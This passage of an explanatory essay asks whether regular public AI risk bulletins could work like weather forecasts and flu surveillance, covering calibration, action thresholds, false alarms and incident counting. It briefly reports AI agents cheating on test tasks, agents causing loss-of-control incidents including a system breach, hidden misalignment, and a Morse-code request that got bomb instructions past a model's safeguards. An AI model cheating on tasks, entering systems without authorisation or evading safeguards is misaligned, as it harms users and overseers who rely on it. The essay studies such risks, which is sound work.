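# Could public risk bulletins for AI models work like forecasts people act on?

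## What is a public risk bulletin for AI models?

A public risk bulletin for AI models is a short report on how likely AI systems are to cause specific harms, and on what has changed since the last issue. Its publisher issues it on a fixed schedule, in the same format, and answers the same questions each time. Weather services and public health agencies have long published bulletins this way. As of December 2026, nobody publishes exactly this for AI, though several organisations do some of this work.

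Such a bulletin would mostly cover models from a handful of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable of the "foundation models", the expensive general-purpose systems on which other firms build their products. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and neither would be considered a frontier model now.

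Developers and outside groups study these models with evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so anyone can give two models the same test.

Many frontier developers have also published a safety framework, which sets out what the company will do if evaluations show that a model is nearing a dangerous level of ability, such as giving real help to a person making a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one. Some promises are firmer than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 25% on whether designated people can challenge management over risk. The framework said that the chief executive and a senior colleague "will likely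 solicit" feedback on high-stakes issues, which is too uncertain for outsiders to plan much around.

### Four features of a bulletin

The schedule matters because if a publisher writes only when there is news, readers can't tell whether a quarter without a bulletin was calm or whether nobody looked. A publisher with a fixed date reports "no change" as a finding.

Fixed questions let a reader put two issues side by side and see movement. Publication gives the buyer, the seller and the regulator the same number, and lets anyone check it later. The remaining feature is easier to overlook: the publisher picks each question because somebody would do something different depending on the answer. "How dangerous is AI?" fails that test. "How often do agents of this kind take actions that their users did not authorise?" passes it, at least for a person about to install one. (An agent is an AI system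 that uses tools and carries out tasks with little or no human help.)

The safety report a developer publishes with a new model isn't part of a regular schedule, as a bulletin would be, and it describes the model as it was that week. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. If an office installs an agent in March to summarise letters and lets it send them in June, the system has changed since the report was written. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a bulletin because Anthropic issues these reports repeatedly and has rules on the dates each one covers and on what it may redact, but Anthropic is still writing about itself.

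A one-off study can't show what changes after it is finished. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* analysed public evidence of how companies responded to outside evaluations, but anyone who wants to know whether they respond better a year later has to wait for somebody to repeat the work. Readers can learn from news stories that an event happened, but almost nothing about how common such events are, because journalists write the stories when something has gone wrong.

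The Chinese organisation Concordia AI built its monitoring platform to fill much of this gap. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, developers' self-assessments aren't standardised or independently verified, and ad hoc outside evaluations don't track change over time. Concordia's first quarterly report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can readily stop them. METR announced in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it aimed to assess loss-of-control risk regularly, company by company.

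### Observations, ratings, forecasts and warnings

People who write about AI risk make four kinds of statement, and readers often take one for another.

An observation is a record of what happened. For example, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for 80 loss-of-control incidents, including a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether 80 is a lot depends on how many times OpenAI ran its agents over the same period and how hard anyone searched for incidents.

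A rating compares one thing with another on a common scale. The testing company Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat to complete them. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A buyer can use these rates to choose between the two models, but not to decide whether 0.8% is low enough to buy either.

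A forecast states the probability that a defined event will happen within a defined period. For example, a forecast might give a 5% chance (an invented figure) that a frontier developer will publicly confirm, between 1 January and 31 March 2027, that one of its agents entered another organisation's computers without permission. On 1 April, anyone could check whether a developer had done so. By contrast, a heading in Anthropic's *Risk Report* calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment (hidden, widespread tendencies in a model to act against human intentions) "very unlikely". This may well be right, and the argument under the heading may be good, but the heading gives no number or date. It also describes a hidden condition of a model, so waiting until a set date won't show whether the claim was right.

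Finally, a warning is meant to make someone act now. In 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government later asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" during assessments, and that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. FAS, an American science policy organisation, has proposed a standing channel for such messages, in the form of an early warning system for dangerous AI capabilities.

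Turning one kind of statement into another takes extra information. To turn a count of past incidents into a forecast, you need to know how much use produced them and how much use is coming. To turn a rating into a forecast, you need to know how behaviour in the test carries over to real work. To turn a forecast into a warning, someone has to weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, which is the idea behind an action threshold. Two people who agree on a 5% chance may weigh these differently and so disagree about whether to switch anything off.

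### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster planners divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. It defines exposure as the people, buildings and other assets in hazard-prone areas, and vulnerability as the conditions that make them more susceptible to damage. A flood in an empty valley is a hazard, but it poses little risk because no people or assets are exposed to it.

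Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the same split to AI, writing it as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

They call the equation "notional" because the multiplication sign only means that the parts interact. In their example of a car crash, a driver can reduce the hazard by going slower, the exposure by choosing less dangerous roads, and the vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt. They also offer a longer version that divides by the ability to cope, because being able to recover from an accident lowers a society's risk.

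For AI models, the natural measure of exposure is the amount of use in which something could go wrong. Vulnerability depends on the setting where the model works, such as whether a person checks the output, whether the agent can delete files, and whether there are backups.

Gray Swan's two cheating rates show why this matters. Suppose, unrealistically, that both agents cheat as often at work as they do in the test. Suppose also that customers give GPT-6.2 Astra a million tasks a day and Gemini 4 Neon ten thousand (both figures are invented).

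| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate in the test (hazard) | 0.8% | 8.0% |
| Tasks a day (exposure, invented) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs with cheating a day | 8,000 | 800 |
| Share that checks miss (vulnerability, invented) | 1% | 50% |
| Cheating that gets through a day | 80 | 400 |

The model with the better test score produces ten times as much cheating because people use it much more. But its users check their work, and once that is counted, it ranks better again. The test score measures only the first row, so it doesn't reflect usage or checking.

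Gray Swan also measures how well a model's safeguards hold up when people try to talk it into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika classify this robustness under vulnerability, so the boundaries between the categories are debatable, but it is still a property of the model. The measurement gives no information about the hospital or bank that installs the model, or about how many people are trying to get such help from it.

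A test score is an incomplete measure even of hazard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes what a system can do from its propensity to do it, and treats both as necessary for judging how likely harm is. It also gives the example of a system that would explain how to build bombs if the user asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

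The United Nations disaster office's *Disaster risk information* (UNDRR, 2017) uses the term to cover hazards, exposure, vulnerability and capacity together. By that standard, "Frontier Hazard Tracker" is a well-chosen name, and "AI risk" would be too broad a title for a table of test scores.

### Who would read it

A hospital considering an AI agent to prepare medication orders could buy it now or wait for the next issue of the bulletin. The hospital knows how many orders it handles and whether a pharmacist checks each one. But it can't find out alone how often this kind of agent goes wrong, or whether that rate has risen or fallen since the last version. Waiting three months would do the hospital fairly little harm, so a quarterly bulletin would suit this decision well.

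An insurer pricing cover for the same agent needs a probability, not just a ranking. If the chance of a $5 million loss in a year is 2%, the expected loss is $100,000, and the premium has to start from that figure. If the true chance is 4%, the insurer loses an average of $100,000 more per policy each year than it estimated. It also has to consider how many customers run the same model, because one fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

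A regulator with the staff to inspect three developers this year only needs to know which three to choose, and a decent rating is enough for that. Standard templates would help, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues for them so that regulators can compare companies on the models they run in-house and have not released. It adds that the regulator's capacity to assess such reports limits their usefulness. California has had a transparency law for frontier AI for about a year and is now working out how to implement it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to matter well beyond the state.

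The developer is another reader, and it has to decide whether to widen access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own precautions. Each successive stage increases exposure to the same model, so a forecast for the developer has to specify the level of access it assumes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* how developers already restrict access or delay releases based on evaluation results, but they caution that those results "alone cannot express risk".

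### Three conditions for acting on a bulletin

Whether any of these readers should rely on a bulletin comes down to calibration, consistency and independence.

Calibration means that probabilities match how often events happen, so about one in ten events given a 10% chance occurs. The insurer would notice poor calibration first, in its accounts.

Consistency means keeping the same question, scale and method from one bulletin to the next. This is hard with AI models. Ziosi and colleagues note that small differences in prompting and set-up can shift evaluation results a good deal, which makes it harder to compare models with each other and over time. If a publisher gives an agent better tools in the spring tests than in the winter ones, a jump in the score may be due to the tools.

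Independence means that the companies being assessed do not control the findings. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose the supposedly external assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block bad results from being published. If a bulletin were produced on such terms, readers could not take a mild bulletin, or a missing one, as good news.

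## Why do people act on weather forecasts?

The weather forecast is the public bulletin most people know best. In a survey cited in *Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023), 60% of Americans said they check the forecast at least once a day. Governments spend more than $15 billion a year on the agencies that produce forecasts, and most forecasts are free.

People keep checking weather forecasts even though forecasters are often wrong, or at least seem to be. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain can't really be right or wrong about a single day, so defining a good forecast takes some work.

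### Three ways for a forecast to be good

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished three things people mean by a "good" forecast. The first, which he called "consistency", is that the forecast matches what the forecaster believes. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 10% but publishes 30% to be on the safe side fails this test. So does one who believes the chance is 60% but just announces "rain tomorrow". Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy calling the omission of uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency".

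Murphy's second criterion, quality, is how well forecasts match what happens. The third, value, is how much people gain by using them to make decisions. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) opens with Murphy's statement that "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." Its examples of forecast users are a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city, and an aid worker preparing for a drought.

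A forecast can be honest, accurate or useful without being all three. An honest forecaster may be bad at forecasting, and an excellent forecast for an empty stretch of ocean may help nobody. Outsiders can check accuracy more easily than honesty. Anyone with a rain gauge can compare a rain forecast with what fell, but nobody can see what the forecaster believed, so readers have to ask whether the forecaster had a reason to report a different number.

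### Scoring ten days of rain

The usual measure of quality for probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better.

Suppose it rains on three days out of ten, and a forecaster says 30% every day. On each of the three wet days, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.7, which squares to 0.49. On each of the seven dry days, it is 0.3, which squares to 0.09. The score is the average of these squares, (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21.

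A second forecaster says 60% on five of the days, and it rains on three of them. On the other five days this forecaster says 0%, and they all stay dry. The score is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.12.

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the days when the first said 30% and on 60% of the days when the second said 60%. But the first gives the same number every day, so the forecast gives readers no reason to act differently from one day to the next. The second lets readers know which five days they don't need an umbrella.

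The Brier score picks up this difference, and it is possible to see where. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, split it into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty measures how hard the question is, which the forecaster can't change. If it rains on 30% of days, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often it rained when the forecaster gave that probability. Despite the name, it is a penalty, so a calibrated forecaster gets zero. Resolution is the average squared gap between those rain frequencies and the overall rate of 30%. It is a reward for telling wet days from dry ones.

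For the second forecaster, it rained on 60% of the days in one group and on none in the other. Both rates differ from the overall rate by 0.3, so the resolution is 0.09 and the score is 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12.

Now add a third forecaster, who picks out the same five days as the second but exaggerates, saying 90% instead of 60%.

| Forecast | Uncertainty | Reliability (penalty) | Resolution (reward) | Brier score |
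|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% on five days, 0% on five | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 90% on five days, 0% on five | 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.165 |

The forecaster who exaggerates is badly calibrated but still does better than the one who said 30% every day. Calibration alone is a fairly weak standard, because anyone who knows the long-run rate can meet it by repeating that rate every day. Readers can also correct for exaggeration once they notice that this forecaster's 90% means 60%, but they can't turn a constant 30% into anything more informative.

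### When is a 30% chance worth acting on?

Murphy's third criterion, value, depends on who is reading. Call the cost of a precaution C, and the loss it would avoid L. Somebody who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Somebody who doesn't will lose L with probability p, which is an average loss of p × L. The precaution is worth it when C is smaller than p × L, or in other words when

p > C / L

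The action threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. Protection is worth buying when the chance of bad weather is above that threshold, so two people can be right to respond differently to the same forecast. Suppose two market traders read that there is a 30% chance of rain, and either can hire a canopy for $20 (all the figures for them are invented). Rain would ruin $100 of the bookseller's stock, so the bookseller's threshold is 20%. Going without a canopy would lose the bookseller $30 on average, so it makes sense to hire one. Rain would do only $40 of damage to the clothes seller's stock, so the clothes seller's threshold is 50%. The clothes seller would lose only $12 on average without a canopy, so it makes sense not to hire one.

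Over the ten days above, the bookseller who follows the constant 30% forecast hires a canopy every day and spends $200. With the second forecaster's numbers, the bookseller needs only five canopies, for $100. The clothes seller gains less. Under the constant forecast, the clothes seller never hires a canopy and loses $120 to rain, while the better forecast reduces the total to $100. A third trader, who would lose only $30 on a rainy day, has a threshold of 67% and never hires a canopy under either forecast, so the better forecast makes no difference.

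The exaggerator hurts only this third trader. The stated 90% is above the trader's 67% threshold, so the trader pays $100 for five canopies, when doing nothing would have cost $90. Bad calibration harms people whose threshold lies between the true probability and the published one.

In this rule, L is only the part of the loss that the precaution prevents. If the canopy leaks and saves only half the books, the bookseller's threshold doubles to 40%. The rule also accounts only for money, so a trader whom one wet day would bankrupt should act at a lower chance of rain than the ratio suggests.

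A publisher who issues a plain warning chooses one threshold for everybody, so "Bring a canopy today" is good advice for the bookseller but bad advice for the clothes seller. If the publisher gives a probability instead, each seller can decide whether to bring one.

### Evidence from heat and cold

Shrader and colleagues used death records to test whether people respond to forecasts. They counted every recorded death in the continental United States between April 2005 and July 2017 by county and day, and matched the counts to the temperatures the National Weather Service had forecast a day earlier. This gave them 13.6 million county-days. They then compared days that turned out about equally hot or cold but had different forecasts.

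The design works because forecast errors are close to random. If meteorologists could predict an error, they would correct it. So if more people die after a bad forecast than after a good one, in the same weather, the likely reason is that they prepared for the wrong weather. The economists also added up deaths over six days to avoid counting people who would have died later that week anyway.

On days with a forecast average above 30°C, each degree by which the forecast was too cool was associated with 0.073 extra deaths per 100,000 people, about 3% of the normal daily rate. Forecasts that were too hot made no measurable difference. On freezing days, the dangerous forecasts were those that were too warm. People seem to get hurt when they expect milder weather than they get.

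Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the typical forecast error would save about 2,200 lives a year. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of around 630. In an earlier draft, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2022) estimated 1,700. Most of the lives would be saved on ordinary cool and warm days, because the average place has only about six days a year above 30°C.

When the forecast for a hot day was one degree higher but the actual temperature was the same, people spent 40 minutes less on leisure and households used 0.14% more electricity. The link between forecast errors and deaths barely changed when the economists controlled for official heat warnings, so most of the effect seems to come from the routine daily forecast. This is encouraging for anyone planning a regular bulletin, since it suggests that people act on routine updates, not only warnings.

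However, people give things up when they act on forecasts. Shrader and colleagues value the lives saved by halving forecast error at $21 billion a year. After subtracting what people give up, they estimate a net benefit of only $2.1 billion, which is still about twice the annual budget of the National Weather Service.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

People also ignore some very serious warnings. LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014) reports that 40% of residents disobeyed mandatory evacuation orders as Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, despite being told they faced "certain death". One popular explanation is that they had heard too many false alarms.

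Some false alarms are unavoidable. The bookseller with a 20% threshold who hires a canopy at exactly a 20% chance of rain will waste the money four times out of five, even if the forecast probability is exactly right. Tornado warnings are similar. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75% of those in the United States are false alarms. Forecasters warn of about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes. They could easily cut the false alarms by warning less often, but they would then miss more tornadoes.

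The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from casualties. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings with no tornado. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after they controlled for factors such as the tornado's intensity and how far ahead the warning came. The study has the advantage of counting real injuries and deaths, but places with more false alarms may differ in ways a regression doesn't capture. Casualty figures also can't show whether the victims had heard earlier warnings and stopped believing them.

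LeClerc ran an experiment to isolate the effect. University of Washington students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 nights, deciding each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most students got advice from a computer aid. LeClerc set the aid to recommend salting once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and half of the advised groups also saw the probability of freezing. The analysis covered 354 students.

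| Aid recommends salt at | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Missed freezes (of 18) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% |

Among students who saw only the advice, raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their decisions, their trust, or how closely they followed the advice. Showing students the probability as well helped much more. With the threshold at the correct 20%, it cut the average expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night, almost half of the way to the $920 that the best possible decisions would have cost. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more closely.

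LeClerc did find some cry-wolf effect, since the students who got the most false alarms did worst on almost every measure. At the other end, students whose aid recommended salt only at a 40% chance of freezing said they trusted it more but followed it less than the middle groups did, possibly because it had missed so many freezes. Stated trust in a warning system is therefore a poor guide to whether people will use it.

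Researchers disagree about how to describe this result. LeClerc and Joslyn published the experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015). A press release, carried by InsuranceNewsNet as *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, quotes their claim to have the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, though a moderate one. Lim and colleagues list the same paper among the research suggesting no such effect. Both readings are defensible, because very high rates of false alarms did some harm but a modest cut in them had no detectable effect. The experiment covered only a narrow range of false-alarm rates, from 53% to 68%, so it provides little evidence about a system that is nearly always right.

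Lim and colleagues review several surveys, and the results conflict just as much. In a 2015 study, Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 people and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though they didn't know their counties had more. Jauernic and van den Broeke found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to seek shelter. Lindell and colleagues found no significant link.

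Lim and colleagues then ran four surveys with 4,162 people across the southeastern United States. On average, people guessed that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, but the real figure for their counties was about 87%. Their guesses didn't correlate with the real ratio, and the real ratio didn't predict whether they said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. People mostly reported feeling relief and gratitude after a false alarm, with no significant rise in anger.

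This is decent but inconclusive evidence against the simple version of the fable, in which every false alarm reduces trust a little more. People were reporting their own past behaviour, and those who take shelter may remember false alarms better than those who don't, which could explain the odd result. The counties had also averaged only about 13 warnings each over five years, so a county's ratio depended a lot on luck, which makes a real effect harder to find.

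False alarms probably do some harm when they are very common, but publishers have little reason to suppress warnings to protect their reputation. Publishing the probability looks like a better remedy, although people may dismiss a low probability, which matters for rare and severe harms. In an earlier version of LeClerc's road task, students who saw a probability of around 20% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, even though salting was the right choice, apparently because 20% sounded too small to bother with. Students did best when they got both the probability and a recommendation.

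In the National Academies' *Practical Translation of Risk in the Public Arena* (2024), an official from the US weather agency NOAA described a "fundamental disagreement" between research that favours probabilities and respected partners who keep asking for a simple message. The official added that there are not yet good data on how and when the public acts on particular forecasts.

### The forecast that leaned towards rain

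Murphy's first criterion, that forecasters publish what they believe, is harder to meet whenever one kind of mistake is more embarrassing than the other. LeClerc notes that forecasters tend to overforecast because people regard a missed storm as worse than a false alarm. Broadcasters are similarly tempted to overforecast rain, since viewers caught in unexpected rain are likely to complain more than viewers who carried an umbrella for nothing.

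In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) checked 169,163 rain forecasts that the American broadcaster made for 42 places. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23%, and it rained 18% of the time. Forecasts between 40% and 90% roughly matched how often it rained.

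Bickel and Kim point to the channel's editing software as an explanation for the bias. Instead of adjusting probabilities directly, its meteorologists changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and an algorithm made the smallest change to the numbers that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated a 5% chance and a 20% chance much the same. The bias runs in the direction that would suit a cautious broadcaster, but that doesn't prove that anyone wanted it, for commercial reasons or otherwise. Shrader and colleagues cite research on a clearer case of bias outside the laboratory, in which forecasts were skewed before baseball games in 1890s New York.

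The cause of the inflated forecasts makes no difference to the user. A trader who hires a canopy whenever the chance of rain reaches 10% would have hired one on all those "20%" days, even though the real chance was below 10%. The cause does matter to whoever has to fix the problem, because rules about conflicts of interest won't repair faulty software.

The channel's long-range forecasts had another fault. Meteorologists rarely adjusted the computer's forecasts for more than six days ahead, and for days eight and nine the computer most often gave a 0% or 60% chance of rain, which implies more knowledge than anyone can have that far ahead. Bickel and Kim found that these forecasts had a worse Brier score than quoting the usual frequency of rain. They also point out that calibration shouldn't get worse with distance, which applies to any difficult subject. Forecasters who know less should move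 their numbers closer to the long-run rate, and can stay calibrated by doing so.

The later study by Bickel and colleagues covered almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. By then the channel's average next-day bias had fallen from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6 in the warm half of the year, but risen from 1.4 to 3.2 in the cool half. In most cases the channel's forecasts were no more skilful than the National Weather Service's.

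Bickel and Kim didn't need the Weather Channel's permission to check its accuracy, because the channel published numerical forecasts for specific places and times, and someone else measured the rainfall. The channel didn't archive its forecasts, so they copied them from its website every day with an Excel macro, then compared them with rainfall records from a government data centre.

### What weather has and AI lacks

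Forecasters can check rain forecasts against outcomes every day in thousands of places. In 14 months, Bickel and Kim collected 4,930 same-day forecasts of exactly 20%, which is why they could be so sure that something was wrong with those forecasts. The AI harms that people worry about most are rare, so a publisher of AI risk bulletins may wait years for enough outcomes to check its numbers.

Meteorologists can use storms from 2005 to forecast storms today because the physics of rain stays the same, and publishing a forecast doesn't change the storm. AI models change within months, so last year's record may be a poor guide to this year's risk. If a bulletin gives a high chance of some failure, the developer may respond by fixing the problem before the forecast period ends. The forecast will then look wrong even though it helped prevent the failure.

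Finally, people who see a forecast of extreme heat mostly know what to do about it. When Shrader and colleagues surveyed 128 Arizona students, 69% said they would change their plans for an especially hot day, for instance by drinking more water or finding somewhere cool. A hospital that learns its AI agent has a 5% chance of causing a serious medication error this year could pay for a second pharmacist to check the orders, but it may not know whether that would catch most of the agent's mistakes or very few. Until someone measures this, the hospital can't fill in L or work out whether the second pharmacist is worth the money, even if the 5% is perfectly calibrated.

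## What can disease surveillance teach about counting AI incidents?

No instrument counts every case of flu the way a rain gauge measures rainfall. Most people who catch flu stay at home, and many who see a doctor are never tested. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, still publishes a useful flu report every week. Epidemiologists call this work surveillance, meaning the continuous collection, analysis and publication of data on harm so that someone can act on it.

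AI incidents are hard to count for much the same reason. When an AI agent deletes the wrong file, the user may not notice or may not tell anyone. Any public count will include only a fraction of the real total, and that fraction may change from year to year.

### How the weekly flu report works

A surveillance system needs a case definition, which is a rule for what to count. The CDC counts doctor visits for "influenza-like illness", which its *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough, a sore throat or both. A nurse can apply this rule without a laboratory test. But it also picks up COVID-19 and other infections, so the CDC publishes laboratory results alongside the counts.

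The definition in CDC (2014) was narrower, and doctors left out patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than flu. The agency dropped this exclusion in the 2021–22 season, so figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. The national baseline, the level above which the CDC considers such visits unusual, rose from 2.0% of all visits in 2014 to 3.1% in 2025–26. That rise doesn't show that the country became sicker, because the definition had widened and twice as many clinics were reporting.

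About 4,000 clinics and other outpatient providers send in these figures. Epidemiologists call such regular reporting points sentinel sites. The sites see only a small part of the country's flu, but if similar clinics apply the same rule every week, a rise in their figures probably reflects a rise elsewhere. They also report how many patients they saw for any reason, a total called the exposure, so the CDC can publish a percentage instead of a count. If a clinic sees twice as many patients with flu symptoms only because it has twice as many patients, the percentage stays the same.

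Some reports arrive late. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) lists nine children's deaths from flu that the agency had learned of that season by 30 November 2026, but CDC may not learn of such a death until weeks after it happens. Statisticians correct for the delay by nowcasting, or estimating the present from incomplete reports. Suppose an AI incident database usually receives 40% of a month's reports by the end of that month (an invented figure). If it has 40 reports so far, the best estimate of the final number is 100. Without this correction, the latest month would nearly always appear to have fewer incidents than the months before it. The correction fails if people start reporting faster or slower.

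Finally, the CDC needs a rule for deciding when a rise deserves attention. Its 3.1% baseline is the average for weeks with little flu over the previous three seasons, plus two standard deviations (a measure of how much the figure normally varies). Each region has its own baseline, from 2.0% in the region that includes Iowa to 4.5% in the one that includes New York, so a week at 3% would be above the baseline in Iowa but below it in New York. For deaths, the CDC sets an epidemic threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the level it expects for the time of year. If ordinary variation follows a bell curve, chance alone will push the figure over the threshold about one week in twenty.

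An AI bulletin could borrow this rule. Suppose a database normally receives 12 reports a quarter of one kind of failure, and the failures are independent of each other. The standard deviation is then about 3.5, the square root of 12, so a baseline two standard deviations above the average would be about 19 reports. A quarter with 17 reports would be a 42% increase but still within the normal range.

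### How to judge a surveillance system

CDC's original guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems list seven attributes, and evaluators now also consider data quality and stability.

| Attribute | What an evaluator asks |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Is the system easy to run? |
| Flexibility | Can it adapt to new needs and technology? |
| Acceptability | Are people willing to take part? |
| Sensitivity | What share of real cases does it find? |
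| Predictive value positive | What share of reported cases are real? |
| Representativeness | Do the recorded cases resemble all cases? |
| Timeliness | How soon are the data available? |
| Data quality | Are the records complete and valid? |
| Stability | Does the system keep running? |

No system does well on all nine, and improving one often makes another worse. A looser case definition finds more real cases but also more false ones. Even the flu report has had trouble with stability. The 2025 government shutdown stopped national reporting for nearly two months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ED flu visits rise in children*.

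### Twice the reports, half the risk

Suppose reports of AI incidents double in a year, from 100 to 200. Over the same year, use of AI triples, and people get better at reporting, so that 15% of incidents reach the database instead of 10%. (All the figures are invented.) Two divisions turn the reports into a rate:

True incidents = reports ÷ share of incidents reported

Incident rate = true incidents ÷ use

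| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 15% |
| True incidents | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| Tasks given to AI | 10 million | 30 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 100 | 44 |

Reports doubled, true incidents rose by a third, and the rate of true incidents per task fell by 56%. A hospital deciding whether to install an agent should care most about the rate, while a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire should care more about the total number of true incidents.

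A publisher who doesn't know what share of incidents is reported can't do this calculation or tell readers whether AI became safer or more dangerous. If the share had fallen to 5% in the second year, perhaps because journalists lost interest, the same 200 reports would imply 4,000 incidents, and the rate would be 133 per million tasks, a third higher than the year before.

### The public incident databases

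The AI Incident Database is crowdsourced and draws mostly on news stories. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in it as of October 2025. The database counts an event once however many articles cover it, which prevents the worst kind of double counting. But minor failures rarely make the news, so the database underrepresents them relative to famous ones.

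People want more from the database than it can offer. In early 2026, an informal post on its blog included the sentence "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* called the post a study in its headline, "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

The OECD runs a similar service, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It separates incidents, in which AI has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. One entry, *AI Weather Forecasts at Risk Due to US Data Cuts*, concerns the Trump administration's cuts to weather and climate data collection. The AI-generated explanation for filing this as an AI hazard is that AI weather models need data, worse data could make forecasts less reliable, and unreliable forecasts could hurt people. Each step is reasonable, but no AI system had done anything wrong, and a power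 cut or a shortage of programmers could qualify by the same reasoning.

This loose case definition makes the monitor very sensitive, but a rise in hazards may only mean that journalists wrote more articles mentioning AI. The OECD does label the entry a hazard, so a careful user can leave it out, and it states in a disclaimer that the monitor's information doesn't represent its official views. The flu definition is loose too, since it counts any visit by someone with a fever and a cough. But the CDC knows how common such visits are when there is little flu, and it has laboratory tests to show how much of a rise is due to flu.

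### Testing the database against compulsory reports

Abraham and colleagues tested whether statistical methods from epidemiology could rescue the AI Incident Database. One of them, Sean McGregor, had introduced the database in a 2021 paper, so this was partly a test of their own work. Instead of estimating an exact rate, they tried to put each type of incident into one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: no incidents on record, which may only mean that nobody has noticed any.
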